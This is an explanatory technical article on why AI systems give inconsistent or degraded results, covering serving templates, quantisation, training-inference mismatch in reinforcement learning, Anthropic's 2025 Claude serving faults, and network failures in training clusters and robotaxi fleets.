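Providers can compare their results with the official service's latest scores of 98.4% on AIME 2025, 91.0% on the text-reading test and 78.8% on the picture test. Moonshot's complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives providers early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and it plans a public leaderboard.

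### Templates, limits and low-precision weights

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one failure of Kimi K2 in detail. Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 test requests, while the same model on the inference engine vLLM made only 218. The engineer who investigated bypassed vLLM's prompt preparation and built the full prompt separately, which fixed most of the failures. This showed that the fault was in the template, the code that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

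vLLM had left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. In other requests, vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the template inserted the list's brackets and labels into the prompt. The program that reads tool calls was also too strict, and discarded commands whose identifiers were in a slightly different format.

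After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 others were still invalid, often because the model tried to use a tool that wasn't listed in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this during generation with a program that blocks tokens that would name an unlisted tool. Part of the model's apparent reliability therefore comes from software that isn't included with the weights.

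Low-precision weights are a separate cause of differences between providers. To save memory, providers may quantise the weights, storing each one in 8 or 4 bits. Four bits allow 16 levels, and if these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Practical methods choose the levels more carefully, but the weight still changes, and every request uses the changed value. Rounding during a sum introduces much smaller errors, which can vary between requests as the batch size changes.

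Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compares providers with a reference, its own installation of the official weights. For gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22% on a tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they processed tool calls differently. For GLM-5.2, some providers cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst scored at most half as high as the reference on a set of hard science questions. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the statistical uncertainty, so large gaps are avoidable.

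The research organisation Epoch AI also found that the choice of provider caused the most variation in its tests of open models. Citing Epoch's data, The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Epoch counted requests that still failed after several attempts as wrong answers, so the low scores partly reflect overloaded services and cut-off replies. Splitting a model differently across GPUs had a "measurable, but small" effect. Software faults can also directly affect which token a model chooses, as a compiler fault did in Anthropic's Claude in 2025.

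### Training and generating with different kernels

Rounding differences can do more harm when a model trains on its own answers. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference engine and calculate the gradients with separate training software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the inference engine and the training software assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because their kernels, order of addition and precision differ. The training method may then wrongly assume that the model wrote the answers with exactly the probabilities that the training software calculates.

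A standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by a ratio:

w = p_train / p_gen

p_gen is the token's probability in the generating engine, and p_train is its probability in the training software. If p_gen is 0.30 and p_train is 0.33, the token counts 1.1 times as much. The ratios multiply over a whole answer, so if p_train were 1% higher for every token, the ratio would be about 145 after 500 tokens. Real differences go both ways and partly cancel, but developers usually cap the ratios so that a few extreme values don't dominate training.

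Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems. Without the correction, the model's average score collapsed partway through training. Training proceeded smoothly with the correction, and also without it when the researchers made the two programs produce identical bits, which required batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, although it comes from one model. *FP8-RL* (2026) also lists instability and collapse as consequences of the mismatch.

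*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that, even with the correction, training adjusts the weights to work well in the training software, but users receive answers from the inference engine, where those weights may work slightly less well. The paper recommends using fp16 for both, since it has three more fraction bits than bf16 and so makes the probabilities agree more closely. The drawback is its much narrower range.

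Mixture-of-experts models need an additional fix, because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a method that records the experts used during generation and reuses them in training. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, computes the model's final layer in fp32. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a version in which generation and training produce matching probabilities, to study rounding separately from other causes of unstable training.

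### When the differences matter

Most chatbot users would never notice a rounding difference. Services usually choose tokens partly at random anyway, and an answer that changes from "Queens, New York" to "New York City" is no worse. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference because it considers variation valuable, but accepts that the effects of numerical differences are "not purely cosmetic".

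The effects on benchmarks are also smaller than they first appear. Even without rounding differences, a 30-problem test such as AIME has a standard error of about 9 points at a score of 43%, so a single run is not a reliable way to rank models. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the best-scoring versions. Between runs with the same starting instruction, up to 9.8% of GSM8K answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. The main difference the study found between two methods was 5.75 points, and it remained 5.6 points when the researchers rescored everything three times on another type of GPU.

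Small differences in score are less reliable. A program that kept every new instruction scoring one point higher would often keep one that had scored higher by chance. Pape and colleagues found one case in which changing the engine reversed a ranking. On the reference engine, Qwen3 4B answered 71 of the 198 GPQA questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 66. On LMDeploy, the scores were 70 and 71. Changing how LMDeploy breaks ties lowered the DeepSeek model's score by seven questions, which would be enough to restore the original order. The other 19 comparisons kept the reference order, so reversals seem to be a risk mainly when models are closely matched.

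Rounding differences can also change individual decisions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points to software tests that expect a fixed answer, and to language models that grade other models' work. If a grader's verdict depends on how busy the server is, the same work can pass at one time and fail at another. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, though default settings may explain part of that difference.

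ByteDance's replay method for finding defective GPUs works only if healthy GPUs produce bit-identical results when they repeat the same computation. An inference service whose answers change with its load can't use the method unless it records and reproduces the original batches or uses batch-invariant kernels, which are slower.

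## Anthropic's 2025 faults in serving Claude on three kinds of chip

In August and September 2025, many users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model. Two of the faults occurred only on Google's TPUs.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs. It sells access through its own service and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Using three kinds of chip gives the company more computing capacity in more parts of the world, but each kind needs its own optimised code. Anthropic wants users to get equally good answers from all three kinds, so its engineers have to check every change to the system on each one.

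| Fault | Start | Models | Service | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own, Bedrock and Vertex AI | From 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | By 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

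### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a 1-million-token window, and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why. One common way to lengthen the window is to rescale the numbers that encode each token's position, which can make a model less accurate on short texts.

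On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the software that spreads requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On the cloud platforms, the share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and was less than one in 250,000 on Vertex AI.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. As a result, a few users got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing. If the system had routed each message independently, a 0.8% error rate would have given a user who sent 100 messages a 55% chance of at least one bad answer, but almost nobody would have had many. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

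### Thai words in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers of its own service. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got answers with a Thai greeting or Chinese characters in the middle, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

In its first public notice about Opus 4.1, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported lower intelligence, malformed answers and trouble with tool calls over 56.5 hours, ending early on 28 August. Anthropic attributed the problems to a rollout of new inference software, which it had reversed for that model. The dates match those of the TPU misconfiguration, so this was probably the same fault. Sonnet 4 users could still get corrupted answers until 2 September.

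### How Claude chooses a token

A language model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more, and the program that runs the model normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Most tokens make no sense in a given place, and each of these has a tiny probability. But if their probabilities add up to 0.5% at each step, a program that picks from the whole vocabulary has a 92% chance of choosing at least one of them in a 500-token answer.

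Top-p sampling prevents this. The program ranks the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top until they reach a threshold p, and ignores all the tokens below that point. Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the four most probable tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 1.5%. The first three add up to 98% and all four to 99.5%, so with p = 0.99 the program chooses only among those four.

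To do this, the program needs the most probable tokens in order, but it doesn't need to sort the whole vocabulary. It can use top-k selection, which finds only the k largest numbers in a list. Even that is slow on a TPU, because nearly all of the chip's computing power is in circuits that can only multiply matrices. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) gives the speed of Google's TPU v4 as 274 trillion matrix operations a second and 4.3 trillion operations of other kinds, such as comparing two numbers. In *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025), exact top-k selection took 27 times as long on a TPU v5e as the matrix multiplication that produced the numbers. That test selected activations inside a model rather than tokens, so the ratio for Claude would have been different.

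Chern and colleagues developed a faster, approximate method. It divides the list into buckets, keeps only the largest number in each, and sorts those. A number gets lost if a larger one is in the same bucket. With L buckets and the top k numbers scattered among them at random, the probability that a given one of these numbers has a bucket without any of the others is

((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1)

Google's numerical framework JAX offers this method as `approx_max_k`, with a default target of 95%. For k = 40, the formula then requires about 760 buckets. The 40th most probable token would be lost about once in 20 selections, and the second most probable about once in 760. The most probable token can't be lost, because it is always the largest number in its bucket. The method mostly loses tokens that the program would rarely choose, so Anthropic could reasonably expect it not to affect quality.

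### Two number formats, two winners

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround for this case.

The cause was mixed number formats. Claude's next-token probabilities were in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor, which handles most operations other than matrix multiplication, is built for fp32. XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions, can therefore speed up a program by running some bf16 operations in fp32, and it does so unless a developer turns off `xla_allow_excess_precision`. The extra precision is usually harmless, but it can cause errors when two steps have to agree and only one of them runs in fp32.

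For example, suppose token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4008. Both round to about 0.4004 in bf16, so the two tie in a step that works in bf16, and that step may pick B as the only candidate. If it does, another step, working in fp32, sets the cutoff at the highest probability, 0.4012, and discards B for falling below it. A was never a candidate, so the most probable token is lost even though neither step made an arithmetic mistake. Anthropic's real code was more complicated, because it splits each model across tens of chips or more and has to compare probabilities across all of them.

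Ordinary rounding differences rarely make an answer worse, but here the program could drop the best token. By 11 August 2025, the engineers had reproduced the problem in a small test program, and they concluded that the compiler was working as designed.

### What the workaround had hidden

On 26 August, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its token-selection code that fixed the precision mismatch and improved how the code handled tokens near the top-p threshold. The engineers removed the December workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

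However, the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault. The compiled version of approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The list could lack the most probable token, which should be impossible with this method. Top-p sampling couldn't correct this, because it chooses only from the candidates it receives. If the 70% token in the earlier example is missing, the program has to pick from tokens that together should have been chosen only 30% of the time.

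The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic doesn't describe the compiler's exact mistake, but the way such compilers work makes this behaviour plausible. Samaga and colleagues explain that a compiler can fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel, for instance by running the first stage of top-k while the matrix multiplication is still producing numbers. A different neighbouring operation or batch size can lead to different machine instructions, only some of which may be wrong. A debugging tool that reads an intermediate result can also prevent the compiler from fusing the operations around it. Monitoring similarly made ByteDance's defective GPUs fail less often, although the cause there was physical.

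The batch size changes with the load, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers who tested it on an idle server might never have reproduced the failure.

Anthropic sent Google's compiler engineers a short program that triggered the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on CPUs. In JAX's source code, the approximate method exists only for TPUs, and the same command sorts the whole list on other devices, which probably explains the correct CPU results. Testing such a program on a CPU therefore tests a different algorithm.

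### Why it took weeks to find the faults

The routing error went uncorrected for 30 days. The TPU misconfiguration lasted eight days. The compiler fault lasted about nine days on Haiku 3.5 and more than two weeks on Opus 3. Users began to complain in early August, but some complaints are normal, and Anthropic opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month.

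Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements. Engineers also try the model themselves, and a small "canary" group receives the change first. These checks did not show the decline users were reporting. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A model that writes one Thai word in the middle of a maths solution can still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that marks only the answer will count it as correct.

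The faults also overlapped confusingly. In the last week of August, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own service could encounter the routing error, the misconfiguration and possibly the compiler fault. A Bedrock user could encounter only the routing error, and a Haiku 3.5 user only the compiler fault. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

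Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers had fewer examples of bad answers to reproduce.

Users learned about the faults gradually through *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's series of public status notices. On 9 September, the company announced that it had fixed two separate faults and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, when it published the full report.

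InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a criticism by Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Hearn noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only prints its results, whereas a proper unit test would check them automatically, and objected that Anthropic's main response was to run more evaluations. The criticism seems largely fair, because the most probable token must always be among the candidates, and a program can check that exactly without a benchmark or statistics. But a test of the top-k operation alone might have passed, because the fault depended on the operations around it. Engineers would have had to test the complete token-selection code on TPUs, at the batch sizes used in production.

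### The fixes and their cost

Anthropic stopped the two TPU faults by rolling back the changes that had introduced or exposed them. It corrected the routing rules so that short and long requests went to the right servers. It also rolled back the new token-selection code on Sonnet 4, although extensive testing had not reproduced the compiler fault there.

As a lasting fix, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation and moved some other calculations to fp32. Its engineers had found during the investigation that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it used to be. Anthropic calls the remaining loss of efficiency minor but gives no figure. The new code can slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, so a few customers may need to adjust their setting of p. Claude no longer depends on the faulty operation, but other programs that use it need a repair to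 the compiler itself, which Anthropic was working on with Google's engineers.

Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters before deployment, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers that handle real requests. Continuous checks are useful for faults like the routing error, which sent requests to the wrong servers, because the model and the servers' software could each have passed a separate test.

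Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind whom InfoQ also quotes, wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. The incident only partly supports that doubt. Code written for TPUs caused or exposed two of the faults, and a company with one kind of chip has less code to test. However, the routing error didn't depend on the type of chip, and neither TPU fault affected customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

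### Healthy chips with faulty instructions

A compiler fault can look much like a defective chip, since both produce wrong numbers without an error message, sometimes intermittently. But every healthy TPU that runs the same wrongly compiled program on the same batch will make the same mistake, so replacing a chip doesn't help, and restoring the earlier code fixes the problem on all of them. A defective chip would keep making mistakes after the earlier code was restored.

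The timing and spread of errors can help engineers tell compiler faults from hardware defects. Compiler faults tend to appear on many servers soon after a deployment, whereas hardware defects affect individual machines at different times.

This also means that the best methods for finding defective chips can miss compiler faults. If both groups of GPUs in a replay by ByteDance's SDCHunter run the same faulty program, their wrong results match perfectly. To find the fault, engineers need to compare those results with results from differently compiled code, such as code for another kind of chip or a slower, exact version of the operation. They must allow for harmless rounding differences, but a candidate list that lacks a token with a 70% probability is far outside any reasonable tolerance.

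### Similar faults at other companies

OpenAI had a comparable fault in February 2024, when ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a change meant to improve the user experience had introduced a fault in how the model chose tokens, because inference kernels gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally again within eight hours. Nonsense in every sentence is much easier to notice than an occasional bad answer, which probably explains most of the difference from Anthropic's experience.

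In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes rather than one large one. When the team ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, some older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. The report doesn't establish whether those machines had defects or just ran less suitable code.

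Codex also sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean. OpenAI traced this to a bug in its constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the output has a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Stray foreign words are therefore a useful sign of a fault in token selection, but engineers can't tell from them whether the cause is specific to one kind of chip. To narrow down such causes, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

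Faults in the KV cache can also corrupt text when a service is busy. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled output, repetition and rare characters from GLM-5, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, during complex programming tasks. Zhipu's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem in a normal test environment. When they simulated the heavy load of the real service, the problem appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

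Zhipu processes prompts on one group of machines and generates answers on another. When a request ended early, the generating machine could give that request's cache memory to a new request while a prompt machine was still writing the old data into it. The model then continued the new request from the wrong context. Zhipu now makes the generating machine wait for confirmation that the writing has finished, which cut the rate of anomalies by more than two-thirds. It also fixed a related fault in which the model could start reading cached data before the data had finished loading.

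Zhipu also found a way to detect the remaining bad answers with little extra computation. Its service uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens at a time and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted unusually few proposals when the text was garbled, and nearly all of them when the text was repetitive. The service now stops an answer when either happens.

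The cloud company Cloudflare uses a direct check to prevent requests from reading one another's cache. As Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains, the server gives each block of cache memory a tag that changes whenever the block gets a new owner. Before reading a block, the server compares its tag with the one the request expects and aborts the request if they differ. In Cloudflare's tests, the check reduced speed by less than 1%.

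Complaints like those of 2025 can also have causes other than chips or inference software. In spring 2026, Claude Code users again reported worse answers, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes to three changes in the product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model write worse code. The inference system was working correctly. As in 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and specific examples from users helped the engineers find them.

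## Network faults in training clusters and live services

Working chips running correct software can still fail to produce an answer if data reaches them late or not at all. Training jobs exchange gradients among thousands of GPUs at every step, and many deployed systems depend on a distant server or remote staff. Delays and stoppages caused by network faults are easier to notice than wrong numbers from a defective chip, but the faulty part can still be hard to find.

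### What a network can do to data

A network carries data in packets of up to a few thousand bytes. It can lose a packet, for instance when a switch receives more data than its memory can hold, and it can delay packets or deliver them out of order. A link can fail completely or "flap", repeatedly going down and coming back. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) connects flapping in AI clusters to a second problem, where the software's record of the network's layout no longer matches the real one. Intact data can also go to the wrong machine, as in Anthropic's routing error. In rare cases, electrical noise or a faulty switch changes the data.

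Most networks resend lost or corrupted packets, so these faults show up as delay. The sender numbers each packet and adds a checksum. The receiver puts the packets in order and discards any that fail the check, and the sender resends whatever is missing. Resending adds little traffic, but the delays can add up. If 1,000 GPUs each send 10,000 packets in a training step and the network loses one packet in 100,000, it loses about 100 packets per step, so practically every step has to wait for a resend.

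Ethernet uses a 32-bit check to detect corrupted data, and about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled packets passes it. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, uses a weaker 16-bit checksum that adds up the data in 16-bit pieces. If two pieces swap places, the sum stays the same and the packet still passes.

Data can also change between two checks. A switch that routes packets rewrites part of each one and computes a new Ethernet check. If a bit flips in the switch's memory before the switch computes the new check, that check matches the wrong data, much as ECC preserves a wrong result from a tensor core. RoCE, a protocol that lets network cards read and write memory on other machines, adds a check that only the sending and receiving cards compute, so it can catch changes inside switches. It can't catch a change before the sending card reads the data or after the receiving card has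 checked it. There seems to be no public count of how often such corruption occurs in AI clusters.

### Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions

Meta published unusually detailed failure counts for the training of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for example for firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected:

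| Cause | Interruptions | Share | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% | 9 hours |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% | 18 hours |
| Other GPU parts | 42 | 10.0% | 31 hours |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% | 9 days |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% | 37 hours |
| Network cards | 7 | 1.7% | 8 days |
| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% | 8 days |
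| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% | 24 hours |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 41 hours |
| Everything else | 16 | 3.8% | 81 hours |

Switches, cables and network cards caused 42 interruptions, or 10%. Counting the timeouts as network faults would raise that to 11.7%, but a hung GPU or a software bug can also cause a timeout. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes the faulty-GPU category as including NVLink errors. If that is right, faulty connections caused more interruptions than those listed in the network rows.

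We calculated the shares in the table from Meta's counts because one of its published percentages appears to be wrong. Meta attributes 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its count is 148 out of 419, or 35.3%, and the counts for all causes add up to 419. Using these counts, GPU problems of all kinds, including silent corruption, caused 64% of the unexpected interruptions rather than the published 58.7%.

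Another figure from this run, 2.78 hours, is often misquoted as the time between failures. It is the 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average. *SDCs in the Wild* gives 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware failures, but Meta attributes only about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and those came about every four hours.

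Failure rates from one cluster don't transfer easily to another. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Llama 3 figures would give about 49 hours for a job of that size.

Automatic systems handled all but three of these interruptions, and the job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, each accounted for less than 17 minutes of it on average.

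### How one link stops thousands of chips

In data-parallel training, every GPU needs the average of all the gradients before it can update its weights. A common method is to arrange the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU sends a piece of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. When a piece has visited every GPU, it contains the total, which then travels round the ring again so that every GPU has it. If one link breaks, the partial sums can't get past it and no GPU receives the complete average. A GPU that updated without it would end up with different weights from the others.

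A slow link does similar harm without stopping the job. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, including one second to exchange gradients. If one link drops to a quarter of its normal speed, the exchange takes four seconds and the step takes 13. Every GPU in the job then does 23% less work per hour, though only one link is faulty. Real systems overlap some communication with computation, which hides part of the delay.

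Meta calls a slow component of this kind a straggler, and found that a single one could slow thousands of other GPUs. Its engineers built tools that rank the most suspicious exchanges, and checking the top few usually revealed the cause. *TrainMover* cites a study in which competing background programs and network anomalies slowed training by about 35% on average. A slowed job is still running, so nothing restarts it automatically, and it may stay slow until an operator steps in.

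Broken NVLink connections are hard to diagnose because the program often gets no clear error code. A GPU requests data from its neighbour, and the data never arrives. Other GPUs then wait for the first one, until a large part of the cluster appears to be stuck. Meta's communication library records which transfers have finished and which are pending, so engineers can trace where the stall began. It also ends the wait automatically after a set time.

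A cluster's design can limit its exposure to network faults. Meta kept the exchanges that need the fastest links inside single servers and used the wider network for data-parallel traffic, which is less sensitive to delay. Waiting for the network also affects the power supply, because a data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts at once when tens of thousands of GPUs pause together for an exchange.

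### A changed layout shifts the loss

A network can also change a model's numbers even when it delivers every bit correctly. ByteDance's communication software combines gradients in a way that depends on the network it detects. *SDCs in the Wild* explains that a failed network card or a change in bandwidth can make the software use a different number of channels or a different algorithm. The GPUs then add the same gradients in a different order, for instance in pairs rather than one after another around a ring, and rounding makes the total slightly different.

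The ByteDance researchers ran the same training configuration on five network layouts, and the losses over about 100 steps differed by about 0.01 or less. These differences are much smaller than the lasting increases of 0.08 to 0.12 that Altenbernd and colleagues produced by injecting faults, and there is no sign that they make a model worse. But they make diagnosis harder, because an engineer who reruns a job after a network card has failed can't tell from the loss alone whether a GPU is corrupting data. SDCHunter avoids this problem by adding numbers in a fixed order.

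### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars that sometimes send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived in a short time that a backlog formed.

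Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that it detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

A backlog can grow quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait six minutes. Waymo has not published the actual figures. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

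Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. SFCTA's summary refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although the figure counts stops rather than cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of all the stops, and people had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases.

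SFCTA reports that at least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The power cut darkened the traffic lights and affected Waymo's buildings, so the company had started calling cars back at about 3 pm. Waymo's account suggests that cars waited at the lights mainly because staff couldn't answer requests fast enough. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

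The evidence for a network problem is weaker. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo's filing does not mention lost connections. Most of the cars later drove on, which fits either a late answer from remote staff or a brief loss of signal. Some cars may well have lost contact, but nobody has published evidence of how many.

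Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should reduce the backlog in a similar event, but only if the cars receive the message. If an earthquake took down the cellular network before Waymo could send it, the cars would keep requesting confirmation and might get no reply.

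More staff wouldn't solve everything. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer.

### When the network itself fails

A clearer network failure occurred in January 2026, when the US carrier Verizon's mobile network went down for much of a day. Verizon confirmed the disruption at about 1 pm Eastern time and restored service shortly before 10:30 pm. Investigators considered a cyberattack but concluded the cause appeared to be technical.

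FreightWaves' *How Verizon’s Cellular Outages Expose Trucking’s Technology Achilles’ Heel* describes the risk for lorries with AI dashcams, which record driving and upload video to the cloud for analysis. Without a mobile signal, uploads and live tracking stop. Some systems store data on the device and send it when the signal returns, which works for records and safety coaching because they can tolerate a delay of several hours. FreightWaves infers which fleets the outage affected from the mobile carriers they use, and gives no count of failed devices.

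The outage lasted at least nine and a half hours. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for only 8.8 hours a year, so a fleet that relied on Verizon alone would have exceeded that limit in one day. If two carriers each failed 0.1% of the time, independently, both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. Real failures are less independent, since one power cut can disable both carriers in the same city.

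Another robotaxi failure in 2026 initially looked like a network fault. On 31 March, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on roads in Wuhan, some of them elevated. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that police called it a "system failure". Customer service told one passenger that there was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud and stopped as a precaution.

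A preliminary investigation reached a different conclusion. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop where they were to collect data. Baidu had not published the cause by September. The preliminary finding is the best evidence available, so the case probably wasn't a network failure. Customer service's explanation is weak evidence because passengers would see the same thing whether a car had lost its connection or obeyed a bad command.

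### Models that tolerate lost packets

Some systems split a model between a small device, which runs the first layers, and a server, which receives the activations and runs the rest. On a poor wireless connection, resending lost packets can take longer than the computation. If the activations fill 100 packets and each has a 10% chance of being lost, all 100 arrive on the first attempt only about once in 38,000 times. After the missing packets are resent once, at least one is still missing 63% of the time.

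*Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (2021) proposes sending data from the device over UDP, which does not resend lost packets, and having the server continue with whatever arrives. To prepare the model for missing data, developers train it with dropout, which randomly removes some activations so that the model does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

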